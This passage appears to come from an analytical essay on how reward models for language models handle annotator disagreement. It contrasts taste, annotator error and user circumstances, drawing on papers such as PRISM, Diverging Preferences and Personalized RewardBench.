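How much annotators disagree also depends on their instructions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, which encourages annotators to give their own view, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply one belief set out in guidelines. A researcher studying opinions about hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

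To show the difference, the team randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The last column uses the same kind of scale as the medical figures.

| What the annotators received | Average agreement | Agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
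| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

A model conditioned on the annotator would detect a lot of personal variation in the first group and little in the second, although the posts were identical. The third group is the most relevant to reward models. Its question sounded objective, but without detailed guidelines people seem to have relied on their own views. A request to pick the more helpful response leaves at least as much room for personal views.

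Descriptive annotation collects people's beliefs, and a belief that a post is hateful may rest on a misunderstood slang word, so descriptive annotation should not be treated as evidence for the descriptive reading. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement under this approach can come from a real difference in beliefs or from error, and that it is hard to tell which because no right answer is specified.

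The wider literature gives little support to premise 4 as a general rule. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, Xu and Jurgens (2026) list carelessness and ambiguous tasks among the sources of disagreement, along with personality and moral values. They cite a finding that annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four tasks. In another case, members of a community labeled gang-related language differently from academic annotators, quite possibly because they knew better what the words meant. Some of the models in the survey assume one hidden true label and estimate each annotator's errors, while others predict each annotator's labels without assuming that a true label exists. Both kinds condition on the annotator, so conditioning does not by itself commit anyone to premise 4.

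PRISM shows how a single dataset can mix the two readings. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, took the descriptive approach and gave participants no guidelines about what makes a response good. But participants rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which sounds like a judgment of quality. In a survey beforehand, they had also rated the importance of various language model traits. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, with fairly little spread, while alignment with their own values averaged 54, with wide variation.

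If someone wants factual answers and gives a high rating to a false one, the rating is wrong by that person's own standard. A defender of the descriptive reading can reply that the choices show what people really want, since what participants said in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for their choices. But Kirk and colleagues suggest that features of the conversations, the models or the task may have weakened the correlation, so the weak correlation is not good evidence that people don't care about facts.

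### Can two people disagree without either being mistaken?

Premise 2 is easy to accept because it is about predictions. If Omar picks Jacob Zuma in the PRISM example about South Africa's president, a model that predicted his pick is correct even though Omar is wrong. Premise 2 in this sense is true for any subject, but it doesn't support premise 4, which needs the stronger claim that neither *person* is mistaken.

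Philosophers call such a case a faultless disagreement. Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement*, presented to the Aristotelian Society in 2003, defines it as a situation where one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. In his example, Olivia thinks Matisse is a better artist than Picasso, and Felicity thinks the reverse. Both know the work well, and it seems each may have exactly the view she ought to have.

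A short proof appears to show that Felicity and Olivia can't disagree about Matisse without one of them being mistaken. Either Matisse is better or he isn't. If he is, Felicity believes something untrue, and if he isn't, Olivia does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them is mistaken. The same reasoning applies to any disagreement.

One response is to accept the proof and say that Olivia or Felicity is wrong, even if nobody can find out which. This corresponds to the quality reading. Kölbel objects that this response leaves no difference between a dispute about whether sardines are tasty and one about how many people are in the room.

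Another response is that the two do not really disagree, because Olivia only means that she prefers Matisse and Felicity that she prefers Picasso. This is close to the descriptive reading, on which the scores for Nadia and Omar are compatible reports about two people. Kölbel objects that believing Matisse is better differs from believing that one prefers him. Suppose someone holds both beliefs on Monday, studies some paintings on Tuesday and changes their mind. On Wednesday they can say that they were wrong to think Matisse better, but right that they preferred him at the time. Similarly, Omar can read the news and say that he picked the wrong president without denying that he preferred that answer when he picked it. On the descriptive reading, his preference has changed, but he had no error to correct.

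Kölbel's own solution is to make truth relative to a perspective, so that a person is mistaken only in believing something untrue from their own perspective. Olivia and Felicity can then both be right. He thinks people can differ faultlessly about chocolate ice cream, but not about presidents or chairs. If one person correctly believes that there are 25 chairs in a room, nobody else can correctly believe that there aren't. People can also be mistaken on matters of taste, for instance by comparing two actresses after forgetting what one of them looked like. An annotator who skims the long answer before rejecting it makes the same kind of mistake.

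MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, makes truth relative in a different way. When Abe says that apples are delicious and Ben denies it, whether each is right depends on the assessor's standard of taste, and no single standard makes both of them right. A developer who judged all responses by one standard would therefore have to count either Nadia's pick or Omar's as wrong, even on a matter of taste. A user-conditioned model avoids this by changing the standard for each user. On MacFarlane's account, however, judging each person only by their own standard fails to account for the disagreement between them.

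Philosophers still dispute whether faultless disagreement is real, and even where neither side is to blame, there may be a right answer. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* (2013) argues that people can disagree about morality without fault even if moral questions have correct answers, as long as "fault" means a failure in how someone formed a belief. Similarly, if Omar relied on a reputable but outdated reference book, he was wrong about the president without being careless. So the strong form of premise 2 is plausible for a birthday message but false for a drug dose, and reward models usually learn from both kinds of prompt.

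### What an annotator's label is for

Whether a label can be wrong also depends on why a developer collects it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extension, evidence and authority.

In the extension role, annotators try to answer as the designers would. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this role because OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions about difficult cases and favoured contractors who agreed with them. Personal differences between annotators are then noise, so there is little reason to condition on them. The exception is when a developer aims to give each user what that user prefers. Coyne allows for nested aims of this kind, but the labels must then provide evidence about the users.

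In the evidence role, a label can give the developer a reason to believe something about a fact, such as whether a dose is correct, or about what a community believes or prefers, such as whether it finds an expression offensive. If the community is just one person, Nadia, her label is evidence about what she prefers. A user-conditioned model that only predicts her choices doesn't need to assume anything more. When a developer checks the data, disagreement between Nadia and Omar is a warning sign if their labels are evidence about a dose, but normal if they are evidence about each person's taste.

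In the authority role, a label gives the developer a reason to act because of who gave it, whether or not it matches any independent standard. Coyne thinks it implausible that a lone annotator has such authority, and suggests that it requires a random or representative group together with the developer's consent. His doubt is about deciding for other people, and applies much less when Nadia chooses the tone of replies that only she will read. Her authority over her own replies is probably the best defence of personalizing by preference, since it doesn't assume that her choices track anything else. The defence is limited because, although Nadia may be entitled to a short answer, her preference for an incorrect dose doesn't make that dose correct.

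Coyne recommends separate training pipelines for different kinds of question. He would treat labels about medication doses as evidence about facts and labels about offensiveness as evidence about a community's standards. He would seek democratic input on political controversies and leave tone mostly to the developer, whose product and reputation are at stake. Developers who personalize tone let the user decide it. If they use one personal score for everything, they let the user decide the dose too.

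Coyne also points out that annotators may interpret vague instructions differently. If a company asks only for responses that are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", one annotator may try to follow company policy, another may judge by community standards and a third may follow their own taste. A latent user variable could then partly encode how each person understood the job, which is a stable difference between people but not necessarily a difference in what they like.

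### Predicting a preference and training on it

Someone can build a model that predicts preferences without believing that only preferences matter, just as a pollster can forecast an election without thinking the most popular candidate is the best. This reply seems right, and it shifts the question from how developers fit the score to how they use it.

Suppose a model correctly predicts a 90% chance that Omar will prefer a confident but wrong answer about a dose to a correct one. The developer could use this prediction to flag answers likely to mislead him, or to look for a wording of the correct answer that he would accept. But developers usually make the score a target. Poddar and colleagues propose training a system to produce whatever scores highest for each value of the latent user variable. Another common method, best-of-N sampling, has the language model write several responses and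 delivers the one with the highest score. Omar would then receive the wrong answer, although the score gap in its favour is 2.2 in both uses.

P-DPO has no separate reward model, so the builder cannot keep the two uses apart as easily. Fitting the language model to Omar's labels already makes it more likely to write what Omar would pick.

Preferences can also become the standard in evaluation. Held-out accuracy counts a prediction as correct if it matches the person's choice, which is the right test for a forecast. But if a team presents the same number as a measure of how good its personalized model is, it is defining a good response as the one the user chose. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) explicitly proposes that the user should ultimately judge the quality of a personalized response. In its experiments, trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another, and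 the reward models' scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings. These results are a good reason to ask the user, but they leave open whether the user's judgment defines quality or is just the best available evidence of it, which can be wrong.

A developer can use the score as a target without believing that quality is nothing but preference. They may think that people's choices are a good enough guide on certain prompts, or that people are entitled to choose for themselves. Kirk and colleagues, who intended PRISM partly for personalization, warn that people's preferences can conflict with their own interests because they are shortsighted or lack information. Their example is participants who want human-like language models despite evidence of harm. To address this, a developer can personalize only some kinds of prompt, or add a constraint that the personal score cannot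 override. Without such a limit, the system treats the response a person is predicted to prefer as the best one for them, even if the developer doesn't believe it is.

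## The view that annotators differ in how reliably they judge one answer

The descriptive reading assumes that people differ in what they like, not in how well they judge. Statisticians who study medical records have long worked from the opposite assumption. If two doctors record different things about the same patient, at least one is wrong, and we can ask how often each doctor is wrong. A model built this way makes different predictions for different annotators but assumes that every question has one true answer, so conditioning on the annotator is a way to correct for error.

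### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when the true answers are unknown. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm uses the error rates to estimate which answers are probably true, and uses those estimates to calculate the error rates. Because each calculation needs the other's result, the algorithm starts from a guess and alternates between the two until the estimates stop changing.

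Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe each mark the same 100 statements as true or false. For simplicity, assume that true and false statements are equally common and that each annotator is equally accurate on both. (The full model estimates how common each answer is and gives every annotator separate error rates for each correct answer.) All three agree on 44 statements. Chloe disagrees with the other two on 30, Ben on 14 and Ana on 12.

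A majority vote provides the first guess. Ana sides with the majority 88 times, Ben 86 times and Chloe 70 times, which gives initial accuracies of 88%, 86% and 70%. On the 12 statements where Ana stands alone, the odds that she is right are then

(0.88/0.12) × (0.14/0.86) × (0.30/0.70) ≈ 0.51,

or a probability of 34%. The next step credits Ana with 34% of a correct verdict on each of these statements, and Ben and Chloe with 66%. Repeating this for all 100 statements gives new accuracies, which give new odds, and so on. The estimates eventually settle at 90% for Ana, 80% for Ben and 60% for Chloe. At those values the odds for Ana are 9 × 1/4 × 2/3 = 1.5, so she is right 60% of the time when both of the others disagree with her. The method has overruled the majority without an answer key.

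It can do this only because it assumes that the annotators err independently. If Ben and Chloe had learned the same wrong fact, their shared errors would look like accuracy. A second solution, with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40%, fits the 100 verdicts equally well, provided that every statement labeled true in the first solution is really false. Most people would dismiss this solution because they expect annotators to do better than chance, but the verdicts themselves don't support that expectation. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a chapter in the guide to the statistical software Stan, describes how to build it into the model as a prior.

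### Reliability in comparisons

For comparisons, the usual approach multiplies the score gap by a number for each annotator:

P(u prefers A to B) = σ(β_u [r(A) − r(B)]).

The score r is the same for everyone, and β_u is the reliability of annotator u. If A scores 1 higher than the other answer, an annotator with β = 2 picks A 88% of the time, one with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time, and one with β = 0 picks it 50% of the time. An annotator with a negative β tends to reverse the ranking, so one with β = −1 picks A 27% of the time.

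Another formula is closer to Dawid and Skene's. It supposes that annotator u reports the true preference with probability q_u and the reverse otherwise:

P(u prefers A to B) = q_u σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − q_u) σ(r(B) − r(A)).

Here an annotator with q = 0.9 still picks the worse response about 10% of the time when the gap between the two responses is very large, as someone who sometimes misclicks would. An annotator with a positive β almost never gets such an easy case wrong.

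Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the misclick formula to train language models. They assume that a "noise-free preference" lies behind every label, and compute the probability that the label matches it. Suppose the model currently gives the response that an annotator picked only a 20% chance of being the better one. If the annotator's reliability is 0.9, the label is probably correct after all:

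(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%.

With a reliability of 0.6 the figure is 27%, and training pushes mostly in the opposite direction from the label.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by a language model, the method raised a Llama 3 model's win rate from 39.3% to 44.4% and a Mistral model's from 26.4% to 28.8%. It gave most annotators high reliability estimates and a smaller group much lower ones. But it produced similar gains on data without annotator identities, where it treated all labels as coming from one person. Much of the benefit may therefore come from discounting surprising labels, whoever gave them. The method could also give a low reliability estimate to an annotator with unusual but consistent tastes.

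Estimates of reliability are easier to check when the true ranking is known. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) let β range from −1 to 1 and estimated it together with the scores. One of their datasets contains about 250,000 judgments by 4,091 workers about which of two photographed people is older, and the people's real ages are known. Their method ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.0% for a pooled Bradley–Terry model. On a smaller dataset about which of two passages is harder to read, the figures were 69.6% and 68.0%.

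These gains are small, probably in part because the makers of the age dataset had already removed workers who failed easy test questions. Shejole and colleagues then added simulated workers who chose at random, always favoured one side of the screen, or deliberately gave wrong answers. As the share of simulated workers rose to 44%, the pooled model's ranking got much worse, while models with a signed reliability held up best.

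*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) applied a signed β to simulated robots that learn from comparisons of their movements. In one task, three simulated annotators followed the true reward and a fourth reversed it. The method learned a negative β for the fourth and used that annotator's labels in reverse. The robot succeeded about 85% of the time, while a standard method that treated all annotators as equally reliable barely succeeded. The method can also learn more from an annotator who is consistently wrong than from one who guesses, because random labels carry no information. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, replacing one random annotator with a reversed one raised the robot's score from 263 to 533.

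### When error and opposite taste give the same labels

The simulated annotator's labels in the robot experiment counted as wrong because the experimenters had defined the true reward. Without that definition, the same labels could have come from someone who wanted the robot to do the opposite.

Suppose that each person's score is a single number times one shared score:

r(x, y, u) = c_u × s(x, y).

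The chance that person u prefers A to B is then

σ(r(x, A, u) − r(x, B, u)) = σ(c_u [s(x, A) − s(x, B)]).

This is the reliability formula with c_u in place of β_u and s in place of r. The user-conditioned model and the reliability model therefore give every dataset the same likelihood and have the same held-out accuracy. A reward-feature model with one feature has this form, and its table of rewards has rank 1.

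If the shared gap is 1 in favour of A, a person with β = −1 picks A 27% of the time. Perhaps A is better and this person usually gets it wrong, or perhaps their own gap is −1 and they report it as faithfully as anyone else. Nobody can tell which from the labels, however many there are. The same problem arises when β is positive. A person with β = 0.5 picks A 62% of the time, either because they judge less carefully or because they care half as much about the difference. The developer's next step depends on which explanation is right. If the person with β = −1 is mistaken, they should get A like everyone else, but if they have the opposite taste, a personalized system should give them B.

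Some tests of personalization fall into this special case. In the two-user data of Poddar and colleagues, the two simulated users always make opposite choices, so one shared score with β = 1 for one user and β = −1 for the other describes the choices perfectly. The same is true of simulated users who always prefer either the longer or the shorter summary. High accuracy on such data is therefore not evidence that the users differ in taste.

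The shared score can also come out reversed, as in the second solution for Ana, Ben and Chloe, because reversing every score and every β at once leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues prove that, with enough overlap between the pairs that different annotators judge, the labels determine the scores except for a shift, a change of scale and this reversal. Their method starts with all scores at zero and weights all annotators equally, so the first update is in effect a vote. With three reliable annotators and one reversed, it found the right direction in all 200 runs. With one reliable annotator and three reversed, it found the wrong direction in all 200 and assigned the reliable annotator a negative β. In practice, "reliable" therefore means in agreement with most other annotators, which is evidence of accuracy only if most of them are accurate.

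*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) describes a more general form of the problem. It divides a person into a reward function, which is what they want, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all their biases and mistakes. Many pairs of reward and planner produce the same behaviour, so even someone who could predict every action would not know which pair is the real one. A preference for simple explanations isn't enough to choose between them. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) adds that a person's behaviour would reveal their preferences to someone who also knew how they err, which has to be learned from something other than their choices.

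### Agreeing about accuracy but not about length

The equivalence no longer holds when people differ in more than one way. Suppose most people give an answer 2 points for being accurate and 1 point for being long. Nadia also gives 2 points for accuracy, but she subtracts 1 point for length. If a dataset contains equal numbers of the two kinds of pair below, a β of about 0.45 fits her choices best.

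| Pair | Most people | Nadia | Best fit with one β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate or inaccurate, same length: picks the accurate one | 88% | 88% | 71% |
| Long or short, equally accurate: picks the long one | 73% | 27% | 61% |

The reliability model treats Nadia as a rather careless judge. It underestimates how well she recognizes accuracy and wrongly predicts that she usually prefers long answers. Her accuracy choices need β = 1 and her length choices need β = −1, so no single value of β fits both. A model needs at least two dimensions to represent her, and with enough labels such a model will predict her choices measurably better.

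A defender of the reliability view can reply that nobody is equally reliable about everything. A pharmacist, for example, may know about doses but not about contract law. *Modeling Annotator Expertise* lets an annotator's accuracy depend on the item, and Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, make the same point about people who train AI systems. The statistical survey by Liu and colleagues describes models in which β depends on the type of prompt or on the annotator's background.

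Reliability that varies by prompt can explain why an annotator agrees with others about medicine but disagrees with them about law. It can't explain Nadia's judgments, because accuracy and length both matter within a single prompt. Four answers to the same question illustrate this.

| Answer | Most people's score | Nadia's score |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and long | 3 | 1 |
| Accurate and short | 2 | 2 |
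| Inaccurate and long | 1 | −1 |
| Inaccurate and short | 0 | 0 |

For any given prompt, a positive β keeps the shared ranking and a negative β reverses it. Nadia's ranking fits neither case, because she puts the accurate answers first, like everyone else, but reverses the order within each pair. A developer can run this test on real data by collecting rankings of three or more responses to the same prompt.

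The defender could let β change from pair to pair. Nadia's reliability would then be −1 when she compares the two accurate answers, 1 when she compares the two long ones, and 3 when she compares the accurate short answer with the inaccurate long one. This fits her preferences, but it would fit almost any others too, because β is now just Nadia's gap divided by the shared gap. It fails only where the shared gap is zero and the person still has a preference. A theory of reliability should predict where someone will go wrong, but this version only restates the choices they made.

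A better defence is to add a bias. Shejole and colleagues describe BARP, a 2024 method that keeps one true score but lets each annotator favour or penalize a group of items:

P(u prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + θ_u [g(A) − g(B)]).

If g is 1 for long answers and 0 for short ones, θ = −2 reproduces Nadia's choices exactly. Her choices therefore rule out the idea that one reliability number explains the differences between people, but they are consistent with one true ranking. The formula also doesn't establish that her dislike of length is a bias. FactorBT, a related method, corrects for influences such as an item's position on the screen, which clearly isn't part of its quality. Length is harder to classify because a longer answer may be more thorough or may just take longer to read.

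### Evidence from outside the labels

The most direct evidence of an annotator's reliability comes from questions with known answers. Someone who repeatedly picks the younger face when asked for the older one has misread the instructions or isn't trying, because the choice isn't a matter of taste. If Omar fails settled questions about doses, a developer has good reason to discount his other choices about doses. If Nadia passes the factual questions and still prefers short answers, carelessness is unlikely to explain her preference. But these results are weak evidence of an annotator's reliability on other subjects, and a developer can only write such questions where somebody already knows the answer.

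It is difficult to identify careless annotators by having an expert check their labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, point out that when an annotator gives an unusual label, a company can't be certain that it is a mistake. They found that on three of four preference datasets, an expert would have to inspect between 100 and 500 labels per annotator to tell an attentive annotator from one who guesses on some fraction of the pairs. This was true even under optimistic assumptions, because most of the comparisons were close. The check is harder still if the expert has different tastes, and the company then also needs a way to assess the expert.

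They propose repeating questions to the same annotator instead. If the annotator pays attention to a share η of the pairs and guesses on the rest, the chance that two answers to the same question match is

½ + ½ η(1 − δ),

where δ allows for some wavering even with full attention. With δ = 0.1, a fully attentive annotator matches their earlier answer 95% of the time, and one who pays attention to half the pairs does so 72.5% of the time.

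Repetition is especially useful when an annotator's estimated β is near zero. The annotator may be clicking at random, in which case about half of the repeated answers will match. Or they may have firm views about something the shared score leaves out, such as tone, in which case nearly all of them will match. Repetition doesn't resolve the case of β = −1, because people can be consistently wrong.

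Stated reasons can help with that case because some contain claims a developer can check. If Omar says he picked the answer naming Jacob Zuma because Zuma is South Africa's president, his choice rests on a false belief. If Nadia says she wants something she can read on the bus, there is nothing to correct. People don't always know why they chose something, so correcting Omar and asking him again would be an even better test than relying on his explanation. If he switches, his first label was a mistake by his own standard.

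Omar's switch would also show that a label can be mistaken even if no ranking holds for everyone. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how well an annotator's feedback is likely to match that annotator's own true values or preferences. The reliability model assumes both that people make errors and that they are all trying to judge the same thing, but this adjustment requires only the first assumption. A developer could accept that Omar and Nadia have different standards and still correct for each one's errors.

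Another test is whether people reverse the usual choice less often as they learn more about a subject. If they do, the reversals were probably errors. If well-informed people are as divided as everyone else, a difference in taste or circumstances becomes a more likely explanation. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman et al., 2026) describes a system that chooses which person to ask as well as when to ask, and applies it to COVID-19 vaccine testing. Choosing the best-informed person makes sense when a question has a correct answer, but for tone, the obvious person to ask is the one who will read the reply.

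Agreement among annotators is weaker evidence than any of these. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recount a study in which UCLA researchers classified television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers agreed closely, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime series full of fights. The labelers followed the same rules reliably, but the rules did not capture what viewers mean by violence.

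Kraus and Kroll place labeling tasks on a scale. Tasks at one end, such as counting how often a name appears in a document, have one correct answer, and anyone who gives a different one has made an error. Tasks in the middle, such as saying what a blurred image shows, leave some real ambiguity even when guidelines define them well. Tasks at the other end, such as deciding whether a remark is sexist, depend on people's own beliefs and experience, and Kraus and Kroll think they have no single correct label. They add that carelessness produces noise in these tasks too. A developer can detect guessing by repeating questions, but has no answer key to show that someone who consistently gives the less popular label is wrong.

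## The view that one standard gives different answers for different users

Nadia may pick the short answer because she reads on the bus, and Omar may pick the long one because he is studying for an exam. They could still have the same tastes, since each might make the other's choice in the other's situation.

This suggests another way to read a user-conditioned score. There is one standard of quality for everyone, and the information about the person supplies facts needed to apply it. In symbols, the score is

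q(x, y, c),

where c is the person's situation, such as what they already know, what illnesses they have and how much time they have to read. This is user-relative quality: how good a response is for a person given that person's circumstances, whether or not the person likes it. Drug doses work in a similar way. At 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, a 20-kilogram child gets 200 milligrams and a 70-kilogram adult gets 700, but both doses follow from the same rule.

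Because the function q is the same for everyone, a response must get the same score for any two people in the same situation. A user-conditioned score r(x, y, u) can differ between people for any reason. On this view, the person's identity matters only because it stands in for facts missing from the prompt. If Omar had begun his question with "I have an exam tomorrow", that part of c would have been in x, and even a pooled reward model could have taken it into account.

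### A novice, an expert and a person with diabetes

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives as one example the question of how antibiotics work against bacteria, where a good answer depends on the asker's expertise. Suppose a plain answer contains four facts and a technical answer contains ten. A crude standard is the number of correct facts that the reader understands and did not already know. A novice understands all four facts in the plain answer but only one in the technical answer. A microbiologist understands both answers but already knows all the facts in the plain one and seven of those in the technical one.

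| Reader | Plain answer | Technical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 4 | 1 |
| Microbiologist | 0 | 3 |

The ranking reverses between the two readers although the standard is the same, and neither was asked which answer they prefer. The novice may even prefer the technical answer because it sounds more authoritative.

If a healthy adult and someone with diabetes who injects insulin both ask how to lose weight, one answer might suggest eating nothing until midday and another might suggest regular, smaller meals. Skipping breakfast is a reasonable way for many healthy adults to eat less, but it can be dangerous for the person with diabetes, because insulin can push blood sugar too low when they don't eat. The standard for both people is losing weight without coming to harm, but the better answer differs, even if they dislike breakfast equally.

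A system that has no information about the user has the same problem as the admissions assistant that left out the Pell Grant. If 3% of users inject insulin, the fasting advice could win 97% of comparisons and still be the worse answer on average, because the harm to that 3% could outweigh the benefit to everyone else.

### Judging the same answer for different people

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from three language models to questions about health and money. Another language model scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a user with a particular profile. People with professional experience in healthcare or finance wrote the profiles, which described users with low, medium or high vulnerability. GPT-5's health answers averaged 5.1 for the generic user. The same answers averaged 5.4 for users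 with low vulnerability, 4.5 for medium and 3.0 for high.

In one case, a user asks how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The answer, which scored 5 for a generic user, recommends eating slightly less, weighing yourself once or twice a week and measuring your waist every two weeks. But this user's profile describes a 17-year-old who has recently regained a healthy weight after anorexia, for whom tracking weight and restricting food could trigger a relapse. The answer advises people with a history of disordered eating to consult a professional, but only at the end.

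The experiment did not hold the standard completely fixed. When the judge was given a user's profile, its instructions allowed it to add a point for users with strong resources and subtract one for users with several constraints. The scoring rule could therefore account for about half of the two-point drop for highly vulnerable users. The team also did not check the judge's scores against human experts' scores. The direction of the result is plausible, as the anorexia case shows, but its size is uncertain.

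Kempermann and colleagues also tested prompts that included facts about the user. With five such facts, the scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, so the models made some use of the information. A system can also collect such facts over time. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a language model read each person's real conversations with ChatGPT and extracted lasting facts relevant to health, such as chronic conditions, family situation and finances. A judge then rescored each response for that person.

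If people share a standard and disagree only because they imagine different askers, they should agree more once they know who is asking. Malaviya and colleagues tested this by adding follow-up questions and answers to vague prompts. For a question about whether coffee is good for you, the added context might be that the asker has high blood pressure. Agreement among human judges rose by 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points, but only one of the six increases was statistically significant. Even with context, on average only 71% to 76% of the judges of each pair of responses agreed with the majority.

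This gives the view modest support. The added context included facts about the asker, such as age and expertise, but also the asker's wishes about the response, such as length, tone and format. Judges could therefore have agreed more because they were checking responses against explicit requests.

### What annotators disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement between annotators in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. Zhang and colleagues counted these pairs as diverging.

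The team read samples of these diverging pairs and identified ten causes in four groups: underspecified tasks, response style, refusals, and errors. The table shows how often each cause occurred. Many pairs had several causes, so the figures add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Style: length | 38% | 44% |
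| Style: format | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style: complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals (four causes) | 4–20% each | 0–4% each |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues report that factors such as complexity, length and underspecified prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. They conclude that most disagreement comes from "individual predilections" and not from annotators' mistakes. But an annotator could prefer short answers because of either taste or circumstances, and the view under discussion depends on distinguishing the two.

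For some causes of disagreement, it is fairly easy to see how facts about the user could decide which response is better. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database. One response describes the server and the other imitates its command line, so knowing what the user wanted to do would probably settle which is better. Disagreements over complexity are like the earlier case of the novice and the expert. If someone has overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and wants an explanation, the better one depends on how much physics they know. But another prompt requests a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", and no fact about the user's health or education would show which poem is better.

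Underspecification and complexity together affect 20–30% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 22–32% in HelpSteer2, depending on how much the two overlap. If every dispute about length were also about circumstances, the share could be as high as 68% in MultiPref and 76% in HelpSteer2. The labels don't show where in this range the true share lies.

Like InstructGPT's contractors, the annotators judged other people's prompts, so they had to guess the asker's situation when a prompt didn't specify it. A reward model conditioned on the annotator could therefore learn that one annotator usually pictures a beginner and another a specialist. That would help it predict their labels, but not determine the asker's actual situation.

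When a user's circumstances are unknown, a good response may be to ask about them. But Zhang and colleagues found that a language model acting as judge gave an average of 6.94 out of 10 to responses that asked for clarification, compared with 8.48 for responses that covered several interpretations. Training on such scores would make a system less likely to ask for the facts it needs.

### Personalized RewardBench

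Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark *Personalized RewardBench* to test whether reward models can recognize what suits a particular person. Its questions come from LaMP-QA (Salemi and Zamani, 2025), a dataset built from posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Each post has a title, which serves as the question, and a longer description of what the asker needs. Salemi and Zamani used a language model to remove purely factual questions, whose answers would be the same for everyone. The model then extracted from each description a list of points, usually about five, that a good answer should address. Human annotators gave these lists an average of 4.9 out of 5 for how well they matched the descriptions.

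Ma and colleagues used these points as personal criteria. For each question, they had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, write two answers of up to 100 words, giving it the question and up to ten of the asker's earlier posts each time. The prompt for the chosen answer presented the criteria as things the user expected to see, while the prompt for the rejected answer presented them as things to avoid. This produced 2,830 pairs in three subject areas.

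Five annotators divided the pairs among themselves and rated every answer from 1 to 5. The team regenerated answers the annotators found unsatisfactory. The ranges below cover the averages for the three subject areas.

| Rating | Chosen answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| Fit with the personal criteria | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

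The rejected answers scored about 3.4 points lower on personal fit, but they also scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on the general measures in every subject area. Ma and colleagues therefore overstate slightly when they describe the pairs as differing only in personal fit.

The paper's example shows how preference and quality can mix. A doctoral student asks, "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?" The chosen answer recommends talking openly with the supervisor and proposing a change of direction. The rejected answer suggests changing the research topic but never says whether to tell the supervisor. Communication with the supervisor was one of the personal criteria, but it was also what the student asked about, so an answer that avoided it could hardly answer the question.

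The team then measured how often reward models scored the chosen answer higher, and the table gives the results as percentages. General models saw only the question and the answers. The models in the table that the team trained, all built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, also received a user profile.

| Model | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle and personal development | Society and culture |
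|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.36 | 75.94 | 75.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.28 | 70.68 | 73.56 |
| InternLM2 7B | 65.97 | 71.69 | 74.95 |
| Bradley–Terry, with profile | 60.71 | 60.26 | 62.41 |
| VPL, with profile | 62.70 | 70.52 | 66.67 |
| PAL, with profile | 52.02 | 56.72 | 57.26 |
| SynthesizeMe, with profile | 59.71 | 58.68 | 61.27 |

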